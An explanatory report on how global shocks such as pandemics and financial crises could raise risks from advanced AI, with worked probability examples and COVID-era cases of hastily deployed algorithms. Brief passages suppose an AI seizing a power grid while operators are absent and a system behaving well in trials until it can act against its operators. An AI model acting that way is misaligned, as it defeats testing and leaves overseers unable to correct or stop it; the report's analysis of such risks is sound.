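# How pandemics, climate shocks and financial crises could raise the risks from advanced AI

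## How one catastrophe can make another more likely

Pandemics, climate disasters and financial crises do most of their harm directly, by killing people, ruining homes and crops, and putting people out of work. They can also leave a society less able to cope with other dangers, which may include advanced artificial intelligence. A government dealing with an epidemic has less attention to spare for the companies that build AI, and a company that is short of money has a reason to sell a product before its engineers have finished testing it.

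A shock here means a pandemic, climate disaster or financial crisis large enough to disrupt several countries. COVID-19 and the financial crisis of 2008–9 were both shocks. A climate shock on that scale might be a drought that ruins harvests on several continents in the same year. The three kinds of shock affect AI in different ways. A pandemic keeps people apart, which raises the value of machines that can do their work. A financial crisis cuts off funding, including what AI developers depend on. Climate disasters destroy physical things such as power lines and factories.

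Advanced AI means systems at or beyond the level of the strongest models of 2026, which can do long and complex work with little supervision. Those models already work as agents, carrying out many steps on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. (The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.)

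An AI catastrophe is very large and lasting harm from systems of this kind. It could result from misuse, when people deliberately use AI for destructive ends. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as examples. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, judged the models of early 2025 rudimentary at both, but the institute's result has made that judgement out of date for cyberattacks. A catastrophe could also result from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Or it could result from concentration of power, if a small group uses AI to gain power that courts, voters, legislatures or rivals can no longer check.

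A shock may raise some risks from advanced AI and lower others. For example, emergency surveillance might help a ruler avoid being held to account by the courts, which would make concentration of power more likely. The same surveillance might also help the police catch someone who is building a weapon, which would make misuse of AI less likely.

### Risk factors

The standard terms come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord separates existential risks, which could themselves destroy that future, from existential risk factors. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) restate the definition of a risk factor as a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people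 less able to respond to one. The idea also applies easily to AI catastrophes, a wider class that includes very large and lasting harms that don't ruin the whole species' prospects.

Ord attached a measure to the idea, and explained it in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Imagine a button that removes the factor and leaves the rest of the world alone. The size of the risk factor is the amount by which total risk would fall if someone pressed it. In symbols, if f stands for the level of the factor and C for the catastrophe, the contribution is

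P(C | f as it is now) − P(C | f at its lowest possible level)

where the upright bar means "given". One can also compare today's level with a higher one, to find out how much worse things would get if the factor grew.

In that interview Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut that risk by about a tenth, or roughly one chance in sixty. Ord guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, and about 0.1 per cent as a direct threat. Ord thought climate change uses up goodwill between states and governments' capacity to solve problems, leaving less of both for everything else.

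Contributions measured this way overlap, so they shouldn't be expected to add up to the total. If climate change raises risk partly by making war more likely, fixing the climate does less good in a world that has already ruled out war. Ord also called the idea "a dangerous observation", because nearly everything affects existential risk somehow, and people can use it to justify continuing whatever work they already liked. The same objection applies to shocks and AI. It is easy to describe how a recession could lead to an AI catastrophe, but much harder to show that this is likely enough to matter.

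### Compound risks and the problem of small numbers

*Compound existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the term as existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events. The entry gives a smaller-scale example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion blocked the separate route that planes normally used for taxiing, so they had to taxi on the runway. The attack alone would not have destroyed the two planes, and without the congestion, the separate route would have kept them apart.

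An AI example of a compound risk might be a system that can seize control of an electricity grid only during the week when a hurricane has driven the human operators out of the control room. This catastrophe requires both the storm and the system. An ordinary risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, but the catastrophe could also happen without it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The wiki entry's examples of compound risks also include climate change that raises international tension and so triggers an AI race (competition in which developers or states give up safety to get ahead). An AI race can start without climate change, so this example fits Ord's definition of a risk factor at least as well.

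Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of two catastrophes coinciding can be very small. Two unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance will coincide only one time in ten thousand. The combined risk can stay small even if the first event makes the second more likely. For example, Ord puts the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic at about one in ten thousand per century. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change, and it multiplied that risk by ten, the extra risk of extinction would be less than one in twenty thousand.

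A shock adds more danger when it is likely and the risk it raises is already large. Ord suggested that even a middling amount of climate change might raise the biggest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten, so an increase of a tenth would add one percentage point. Pandemics and recessions are also common enough for this reasoning to apply. But the result depends on the starting estimate. For someone who puts the AI risk at one in a thousand, the same increase adds one chance in ten thousand, and that person can sensibly worry about other things first. Ord described the exercise as "just me kind of sketching out some combinations of numbers".

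### How crises become entangled

Ord's measure gives the size of an effect but not its mechanism. The most useful scheme for describing mechanisms comes from research on what some scholars call polycrisis. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a global polycrisis as a set of crises in different global systems whose causal entanglement seriously damages humanity's prospects. Together, the crises do harm that differs from, and usually exceeds, what they would have done separately.

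The model starts with a single system, such as world finance, in which stresses build up slowly and weaken whatever normally holds it steady. Then a fast event, the trigger, pushes the system into crisis. Before 2008, the stresses included a growing trade in opaque securities built on overvalued housing, and banks that held large amounts of one another's debt. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a cascade of defaults. In this model, a crisis needs both parts, and the trigger multiplies the effect of the stresses. If AI governance behaves similarly, how much a pandemic raises AI risk depends on the stresses already present. The same pandemic would do less damage in a year when regulators have staff and money than in a year when they are already struggling.

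Lawrence and colleagues then describe how trouble in one system can involve others.

- Several systems may suffer from a common stress. An ageing population burdens hospitals and public finances alike. For AI, rivalry between the United States and China could weaken cooperation on disease control and cooperation on AI safety in the same years.
- One crisis may set off or worsen another, which they call a domino effect. COVID-19 deepened inequality, and heavy government spending in response triggered inflation. A domino path to AI might run from a pandemic to a recession, and from the recession to an AI developer that lays off its safety staff.
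- Crises may feed back on one another. Economic turmoil gives populist leaders an opening to weaken the rule of law. Those leaders then cut their economies off from the rest of the world, which generally makes the turmoil worse, and they exploit the new grievances to gather still more power. With AI, a recession might push firms to automate, the workers who lose their jobs would spend less, and the deeper recession would push firms to automate further.

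The AI examples in that list are hypotheses. Lawrence and colleagues do not include AI among the crises they analyse. They accept that one crisis can occasionally dampen another, as when a stock-market crash leads to a communications outage that slows panicking traders.

Some critics say the term "polycrisis" is unnecessary because crises have always intersected. Lawrence and colleagues agree that they have, and count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crash of 2008–9 as earlier polycrises. But they argue that the connections are now far denser, citing a twelvefold rise in the value of world merchandise trade between 1980 and 2022. They also point out that shocks are not independent. A warmer climate, for example, brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes new diseases more likely. Anyone studying how a pandemic would affect AI may therefore need to consider a food shortage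 and a debt crisis at the same time.

In Bales's model of AI risk, AI itself causes harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which aggravate one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. This report instead considers shocks that start outside AI, though the two can overlap. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, for example, the resulting pandemic is itself an AI disaster.

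### The arithmetic of a shock

A standard rule of probability puts these ideas into a single sum. Let C be an AI catastrophe within some fixed period, say ten years, and let S be a shock in the same period. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C|S) + P(not S) × P(C|not S)

The total chance of catastrophe is an average of the chance with a shock and the chance without one, weighted by how likely a shock is. In a strict compound risk, catastrophe cannot happen without a shock, so the chance without one is zero.

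The figures in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of a shock is 0.3, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.07 with a shock and 0.05 without one. The total chance of an AI catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.056. If shocks never happened, it would be 0.05, so the possibility of a shock adds 0.006, a little over a tenth of the total risk. This is the same comparison as Ord's button, with the shock as the risk factor.

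The 0.07 combines several separate effects. Suppose a shock leads to hastier deployment of AI, which multiplies the risk by 1.3, and to weaker oversight, which multiplies it by 1.2. Suppose it also slows the development of AI, because money, chips or staff run short, and that this delay multiplies the risk by 0.9. The product of the three is about 1.4, and 1.4 times 0.05 gives 0.07.

The first two factors push the risk up and the third pulls it down, so the sign of the answer depends on how strong the third one is. With the other two factors unchanged:

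| Factor for slower development | Product of the three factors | Chance of catastrophe with a shock | Total chance of catastrophe | Change due to shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.070 | 0.056 | +0.006 |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.001 |

With one factor at 0.6, the shock makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely, even though it also makes deployment hastier and oversight weaker. Someone who lists only the harmful channels will miss this effect. The factor for oversight could also fall below 1 if the shock frightened governments into writing stronger rules.

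If the slowdown delays advanced AI by three years, part of the danger moves beyond the end of the ten-year period. That lowers the ten-year risk figure, but people are safer in the long run only if someone uses the extra years to improve the systems or the rules.

Multiplying the factors also takes for granted that the channels are independent, meaning that each one has the same proportional effect whatever the others are doing. That is probably wrong here. Hasty deployment does more damage when no inspector is there to catch the mistakes. If the combination raises the risk by a further fifth, the chance of catastrophe after a shock becomes 0.084 instead of 0.07. The error can run the other way too. Perhaps developers hurry partly because oversight is weak, in which case the 1.3 and the 1.2 count some of the same harm twice. If their true joint effect is 1.35, the figure drops to 0.061. (Multiplication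 also breaks down when the starting risk is high: 1.4 times 0.8 is more than certainty.)

### Why correlation is not enough

The formula above holds for any two events, related or not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a similar sum, which splits the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment according to whether an AI-mediated catastrophe comes first. The split does not assume that the events are independent, but treating the catastrophe as a cause of the final outcome requires a separate explanation of how it contributes.

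A second invented example shows how misleading the figures can be. Suppose tension between great powers is high in half of all possible decades. In a tense decade, the chance of a shock is 0.5 and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.077. In a calm decade, the chances are 0.1 and 0.035. Suppose also that tension raises both risks, but shocks themselves have no effect on AI risk. Five out of six shocks will then fall in tense decades. Someone who tallied the results over many decades would find a 0.3 chance of a shock, a 0.07 chance of an AI catastrophe in decades with a shock, and a 0.05 chance in decades without one.

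These numbers are the same as in the first worked example, where preventing every shock would have cut the risk from 0.056 to 0.05. In this case, preventing every shock would not reduce the risk from AI at all, and reducing the tension would have been a better use of the effort.

Policymakers need to know which global risks affect which others, and by what steps. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) presents climate change, weapons of mass destruction and the military use of AI as "deeply interconnected". That may well be true, but the description alone does not explain how. Lawrence and colleagues make the same criticism of the World Economic Forum's annual risk maps. The maps link risks that are likely to appear together, leave out cases in which one risk makes another less likely, and rely on surveys of leaders and experts in business.

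A causal claim compares what happened after a shock with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, and crises on this scale are too few and too different for a controlled comparison. Lawrence and colleagues suggest process tracing, a social science method in which the researcher follows a single case and looks for evidence that each step led to the next.

If a company skipped tests and released a model that caused harm during a pandemic, an investigator trying to determine whether the pandemic contributed would first ask whether the company had already planned to release the model that month. If it had not, the investigator would need to find out whether managers skipped the tests because the testers were ill, because a health ministry was pleading for the product, or because a rival was about to launch. The investigator would also need to establish whether the tests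 would have found the fault and whether the fault caused the harm. The conclusion would be only as reliable as the least certain of these steps. Even with good evidence for every step, the investigator would have explained only one case and learned little about the average effect of pandemics, which also includes the releases they delayed.

### What estimates exist

Nobody has measured how much a shock changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. No AI catastrophe on the scale considered here has happened, so there are no frequencies to compare, and the published numbers are guesses or assumptions. The most relevant is Ord's "tenth", which concerns climate change and which Ord invited others to challenge.

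In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) describe five scenarios for the next fifty years: a climate cataclysm, a world war, runaway AI, an escape from a synthetic-biology laboratory, and a long boom that ends in collapse. They translate each scenario into growth rates for 19 indicators, such as trade as a share of the world economy, and then combine the scenarios to estimate what happens when disasters coincide. In the worst combination, which they call the "monster" scenario, they multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3 to allow for disasters making one another worse.

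That multiplier is an assumption that Undheim and Ahmad fed into the model, not a finding. The model shows that the number of catastrophes needed to cause severe effects depends heavily on how the catastrophes are assumed to interact. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that two simultaneous catastrophes do twice the damage of one, severe effects began only after five to seven catastrophes. That number fell to three to five (in the paper's summary) or "two or more" (in its conclusion) when they assumed that catastrophes amplify each other. The right multiplier for AI remains unknown. The model is also narrower than its title suggests. Undheim and Ahmad say that they modelled only the effects on economic growth and decline, with patterns of recovery drawn largely from the Great Depression, and the model doesn't estimate the probability that AI escapes control or that anyone seizes power with it.

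Single links in the chain are easier to study, and COVID-19 provides some evidence. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk on how the risks had changed, Ord recalls expecting that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. There was some unity at first, but within months the response had split along national and political lines. Ord had also thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, but felt that neither met those expectations. This fits the idea that a crisis strains the capacity to deal with other dangers, although it is one observer's reading of one pandemic and does not concern AI.

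In the same talk, Ord reports that racing between AI developers grew sharply in the years after the book, first among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and then, in 2023, among some of the largest companies in the world. This overlapped with the pandemic and its aftermath, but the timing alone doesn't show that the pandemic contributed. Ord gives a separate reason for the commercial pressure. Language models need so much computing power that the laboratories came to depend on corporate partners, who wanted products quickly.

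## Deploying AI before it has been tested

The worked example above used an invented figure, in which hasty deployment multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1.3. COVID-19 gives some idea of how such haste comes about and what goes wrong. The AI of 2020 was far weaker than today's, and most of the evidence concerns narrow tools that scored patients or sorted videos. But people deciding whether to use a more capable system would face much the same choice.

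### How an emergency changes the decision

In April 2020 dozens of American hospitals were using software called the Deterioration Index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built it before the pandemic, without data on the new disease. Hospitals normally test such a tool on hundreds of their own patients and refine the algorithm before changing their routines to use it. According to the news site STAT, summarised in KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, hospitals had no time for this during the pandemic, and many were still struggling to find out whether the tool worked.

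The emergency had made it more dangerous to wait. While a hospital tested the index, doctors on crowded wards would have to decide who needed intensive care without any help it might give. Testing had also become harder, because few people had yet had the disease and the staff who might have studied them were busy treating them.

A crisis also changes what people are blamed for. A manager who installs an unproven tool normally has to answer for its mistakes, but during an epidemic may have to explain why a tool that could have saved lives went unused. A doctor who speaks of erring on the side of patient care, as in the headline of that summary, has come to see using the tool as the cautious choice. Regulators face the same pressure, and if they waive their requirements, nobody else is responsible for making hospitals and doctors wait.

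Early use can still be the right decision. Suppose a tool has a probability p of working. If it works, it saves B lives a week. If it doesn't, it costs H lives a week for the D weeks before someone notices and withdraws it. Testing takes T weeks and always gives the right answer. Then

expected cost of testing first = p × B × T

expected cost of deploying now = (1 − p) × H × D

The first line is the number of people who die while a good tool is not in use, and the second is the number harmed by a bad tool. In the table, which uses invented figures, testing takes four weeks and a bad tool kills five people a week.

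| Situation | p | B | D | Cost of testing first | Cost of deploying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 | Test first |
| Emergency | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 24 | 8 | Deploy now |
| Emergency, fault goes unnoticed for half a year | 0.6 | 10 | 26 | 24 | 52 | Test first |
| Emergency, one tool in twenty works | 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 19 | Test first |

The emergency makes a good tool five times as valuable, which is enough to make early use the better choice. Early use loses that advantage if nobody is watching for faults or if most of the available tools are bad.

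As a middle course, a hospital could use the tool for a random half of its patients during the four weeks of testing. With the figures for a plain emergency, it would lose half the benefit of a good tool (12 lives) and suffer half the harm of a bad one (4 lives), for a total of 16. This is better than waiting, and much better than a fault that lasts half a year. It is a poor choice when only one tool in twenty works, because most trials would expose patients to a bad tool. But a hospital can test a prediction tool on stored records first, which exposes nobody to its mistakes.

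These calculations hold only if the harm stops once someone withdraws the tool, which may not be true of advanced AI. Suppose a system brings the benefits in the emergency row, but also has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and that four weeks of testing would reveal the danger. The expected loss is 100 lives, far more than the 24 that would be lost because of the delay. A small chance of an irreversible disaster can therefore be reason enough to test first, even in an emergency that would justify deploying almost any ordinary tool untested.

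### Hundreds of models, few of them sound

The fullest evidence on how many of the tools of 2020 were any good comes from *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review that the medical journal BMJ published and then updated for two years. Wynants and colleagues looked for every published model, from simple scoring rules to machine learning, that used data on individual patients to predict something about COVID-19. The first update, which covered studies up to 7 April 2020, included 66 models, 34 of them for diagnosing the disease from medical images. Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

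By the final version, in July 2022, the collection had grown to 731 models or validations (tests of an existing model on new patients). The last round of analysis covered the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how ill a patient would become. Of these, 545 were at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 381 newly built models were at low risk.

The ratings come from a standard checklist that covers how the researchers chose their patients, defined the predictors and the outcome, and did their statistics. A high rating means that the model's reported accuracy is probably overstated, though the model may still work. The most common fault, found in two-thirds of cases, was too little data. The typical new model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. A model fitted to so few people easily picks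 up chance patterns that don't hold for other patients. About one in six of the new models had no validation. Even so, about two-fifths came in a form that doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator.

Wynants and colleagues did find a few models that performed adequately. Two of these, the PRIEST score and Carr's model, added a few measurements to NEWS2, an early-warning score that predates the pandemic. The few also included the QCovid models, which estimated the risk of hospital admission and death across the British population. Models for the general population typically drew on more than a million records. Researchers could build a sound model within months, and starting from a tested score or a very large set of records seems to have helped.

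Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020. They excluded those that were off topic or too poorly documented to reproduce, which left 61 (62 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

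Many of the faults let a model score well without learning anything about COVID-19.

- Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia cases in children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could get the right answer by telling children from adults.
- In some papers, the researchers had decided which patients had the disease by looking at the same images that the model would then read. The answer had leaked into the question. A model tested this way shows only that it can agree with whoever labelled the images.
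- Very sick patients often can't stand, so radiographers X-ray them from the front instead of from behind. A model can learn to recognise the angle and report it as severe disease.
- Researchers merged public collections of images and released them under new names, without noticing that one collection already contained another. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". Anyone who trained a model on one collection and tested it on another might be testing it on images that it had already seen. One team did exactly this, believing that it had an independent test.

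The review describes an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays and trained a model on what remained. The model could still identify almost perfectly which collection an image came from, presumably from features such as borders and labels. A model trained on COVID-19 images from one collection and healthy lungs from another could therefore appear to diagnose the disease accurately when it was only recognizing the collection. Testing on images from a new hospital would often have exposed this, but 47 of the 61 papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data.

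Roberts and colleagues blame the urgency of the pandemic for some of the unsuitable data, and poor use of machine learning for the other problems. A comparison with models published before the pandemic suggests that poor use of machine learning was the larger cause. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2021) applied the same checklist to medical models published in 2018 and 2019, and rated 87 per cent of them at high risk of bias. The figure for COVID-19 models was 90 per cent. The two reviews cover different kinds of model, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the pandemic made the average model much worse. The pandemic did lead researchers to build hundreds of models in a hurry, when hospitals were unusually willing to try them.

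Neither COVID-19 review measured harm to patients, and most of the models they covered may never have been used in practice. Wynants and colleagues mention other models that doctors used even though no scientific paper had described them. The reviews don't show how good those models were.

### A score on every chart

Early in the pandemic, Epic reported that 21 organisations were using its index for more than 16,000 people with COVID-19, and cited a study from six health systems as showing that it worked. Two physicians, Vishal Khetpal and Nishant Shah, wrote in *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* (Undark, 2021) that hundreds of hospitals, including their own, displayed a score on the chart of every admitted patient. They objected that nobody independent had checked the index before it spread. Epic gave doctors a list of the variables and a rough idea of their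 weights, but withheld the equations and the underlying data.

A later independent test, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), compared the scores of 392 COVID-19 patients at a large academic hospital with their outcomes. Of these patients, 103 needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who deteriorated and one who did not, the index gave the first a higher score 79 per cent of the time, which is respectable. The scores did not differ by race or sex. Such differences had been one of the worries about proprietary tools.

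As an alarm it was much weaker. At the threshold that the study examined for high risk, about three-quarters of the patients whom the index flagged did deteriorate, typically a day after the first warning. But it flagged only 39 per cent of those who deteriorated. Some 60 of the 103 never crossed the line. A doctor who took a high score as a reason to look harder at a patient would have gained something from the index, while one who took a low score as a reason to relax could have missed most of the people in danger. (How often doctors lean on a machine in that way when they are short of time is a question for the next section but one.)

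The study used records from 9 March to 20 May 2020, so ten weeks of data from one hospital were enough to find the weakness. A health system that had first run the index without showing doctors the scores, and compared those scores with outcomes as they came in, could have found the same weakness by early summer. Four years later, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared Epic's index with five other scores, noted that there was still little information on how such tools compared with one another.

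Many hospitals also made their own tools. MedCity News' *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes models for predicting who would test positive when swabs ran short, and for deciding whom to call first about antibody treatment. These uses made the tools part of rationing. A fault could send scarce help to the wrong patients without causing a failure dramatic enough to notice, so D in the sum above would be long.

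### What the regulator waived

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires makers of moderately risky medical devices to notify it before selling a significantly changed version, and to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In spring 2020 the FDA suspended this requirement for many products. *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices* (Mezher, 2020) reported that companies could alter image-analysis software to measure the lungs or identify signs of COVID-19 without notifying the agency, provided that the change created no "undue risk".

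Makers still had to validate their changes, according to Mintz's *FDA Expands Focus for COVID-19 Response* (2020), a law firm's guide to the new policies. But they no longer had to show the FDA the results before selling the product. For software that let pathologists examine slides from home, the agency also allowed companies to sell new products that it had never cleared for any use.

The FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring* (2020) allowed changes to devices such as heart monitors and oximeters if the software only supported a decision and the doctor or patient could review the basis for its advice. Devices still counted as an undue risk if they were meant to determine when a patient needed immediate treatment or if doctors would mainly rely on them. But the FDA also stopped enforcing special requirements that included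 clinical data for computerised tests of cognition and certain seizure monitors, because such data had become harder to collect. The agency issued the policy without first asking for public comment.

On paper the waiver was careful, covering only low-risk uses of named products for the length of the emergency. But Epic's index, which comes close to judging when a patient needs urgent attention, spread without needing the waiver. *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters*, a commentary on the evaluation of such tools, explains that the index may have met the criteria for regulation as a medical device, but that some of the criteria were vague and the status of models released before them was uncertain. Tools that hospitals built for themselves faced no federal standards. The riskier deployment therefore happened in a regulatory gap that existed before the pandemic, and better drafting of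 the emergency rules would not have closed it.

In May 2020 Mintz thought the relaxed standards were unlikely to become permanent, but some nearly did. In January 2021, in the last days of the Trump administration, the health department proposed to permanently end premarket notification for 84 types of device. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* (2021) reported that the list included AI software for finding disease on scans, and that the main American radiology societies objected. The new administration withdrew the plan in April. Its notice, FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), states that officials had found no evidence that the department told the FDA beforehand. The department had based its case on a count of reported accidents, and took a lack of reports as a sign of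 safety. But when a model misses a tumour, an accident report is seldom filed, because nobody knows about the miss at the time.

### Moderators and examiners

YouTube made a similar choice, with less at stake, when it sent many of its human reviewers home in March 2020. Reviewers normally check the videos its software flags, and each quarter they find that millions break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could remove only what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos unchecked, which would take down some innocent ones. It chose the second and accepted lower accuracy in enforcing its rules on violent extremism and child safety.

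YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. The number of videos restored after an appeal rose from 41,000 to 161,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The share of challenged removals that YouTube reversed therefore rose from about a quarter to about half.

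The true error rate is unknown, but it is at least 1.4 per cent, the share of removed videos that were later restored. People appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of removals, and those who did were probably surer than most that they had done nothing wrong. The company itself said that accuracy fell and that it had expected this.

YouTube also limited the damage. It mostly didn't issue "strikes", the penalties that can cost a user an account, unless a person had reviewed the video, and it put extra staff on appeals. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing human reviewers back by September 2020. YouTube could easily undo mistakes, had a steady count of them from appeals, and reversed its decision within about six months.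 Few of the hospitals that used untested scores had a similar count of their mistakes.

England's exam grades were harder to undo. The government cancelled school exams in March 2020, and the regulator, Ofqual, had until August to produce grades without them. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the rankings but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, with an adjustment for the current pupils' earlier attainment. It then assigned the grades in rank order. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions because there were too few past results to use.

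When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. A strong pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades had little chance of getting one. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm and gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. By then, universities had already turned some applicants away because of their original grades.

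Ofqual's interim report on that summer's awards (2020) describes how it tested several versions of its method by using them to reproduce the 2019 grades. Teachers hadn't ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of those pupils' exam results instead. The test therefore left out the errors teachers make in ranking, which were part of the system that real pupils would face. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to help in the spring, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted. Time was short, but consulting more reviewers would not have taken much longer, and the central objection could be seen without data, since a pupil's grade depended on how earlier pupils at the school had done.

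### Where testing kept pace

Some people were both quick and careful. The RECOVERY trial, which Oxford researchers ran across British hospitals, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after they drafted the protocol. Doctors randomly assigned consenting patients to usual care, either alone or with one of several existing drugs, and recorded who was alive after 28 days. The researchers kept the paperwork short enough for staff on crowded wards to complete.

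In June 2020 the trial found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent, but seemed to do no good, and possibly some harm, for those who needed no oxygen. It also found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already giving, did not reduce deaths. The FDA had authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine in March, and withdrew the authorisation in June. In the meantime, the untested treatment had created a need for another emergency product. The FDA authorised a wearable heart monitor for COVID-19 patients whose treatment could disturb the rhythm of the heart, and Mintz notes that the agency gave hydroxychloroquine as an example of such a treatment.

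The trial took the middle course from the worked example. Patients did not have to wait for a drug that might help, and doctors found out within three months which drugs to stop using. Hospitals could test a prediction tool in the same way, by showing its scores on some wards and hiding them on others.

Hurricane forecasters can test AI even more easily, because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared Google DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30 per cent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. Human forecasters still issue the official forecast, so a poor forecast from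 the model need not mislead anyone.

Testing a medical AI system properly can take years. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a randomised trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial started in 2021 and could not have been much shorter, because the researchers had to wait until the women's next screening to count the cancers that the first one had missed.

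How quickly people can test something depends on how soon its failures become visible. Failures take 28 days to show for a drug against an acute infection, and five days for a storm-track forecast. For the most serious dangers from advanced AI, there may be no such period. A system that would act against its operators only when it had the means to succeed could behave well throughout any trial of practical length, and nobody would want to wait for the harm to happen. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour in a simulation. These tests require time and skilled people, and an emergency makes both scarce.

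### Attacks, patches and outages in 2026

In autumn 2026 AI itself forced many organisations to choose between speed and testing. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

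Defenders have also been using AI to find software flaws, which they then have to repair. A careful engineer tests each repair, or patch, on a copy of the system first, in case it breaks something else. If attackers can find the same flaw within days, each day of testing leaves the system exposed. Like the hospital, defenders have to weigh the risk of skipping tests against the harm of delay, which here is a possible break-in rather than an untreated patient.

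Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching flaws that AI had found.

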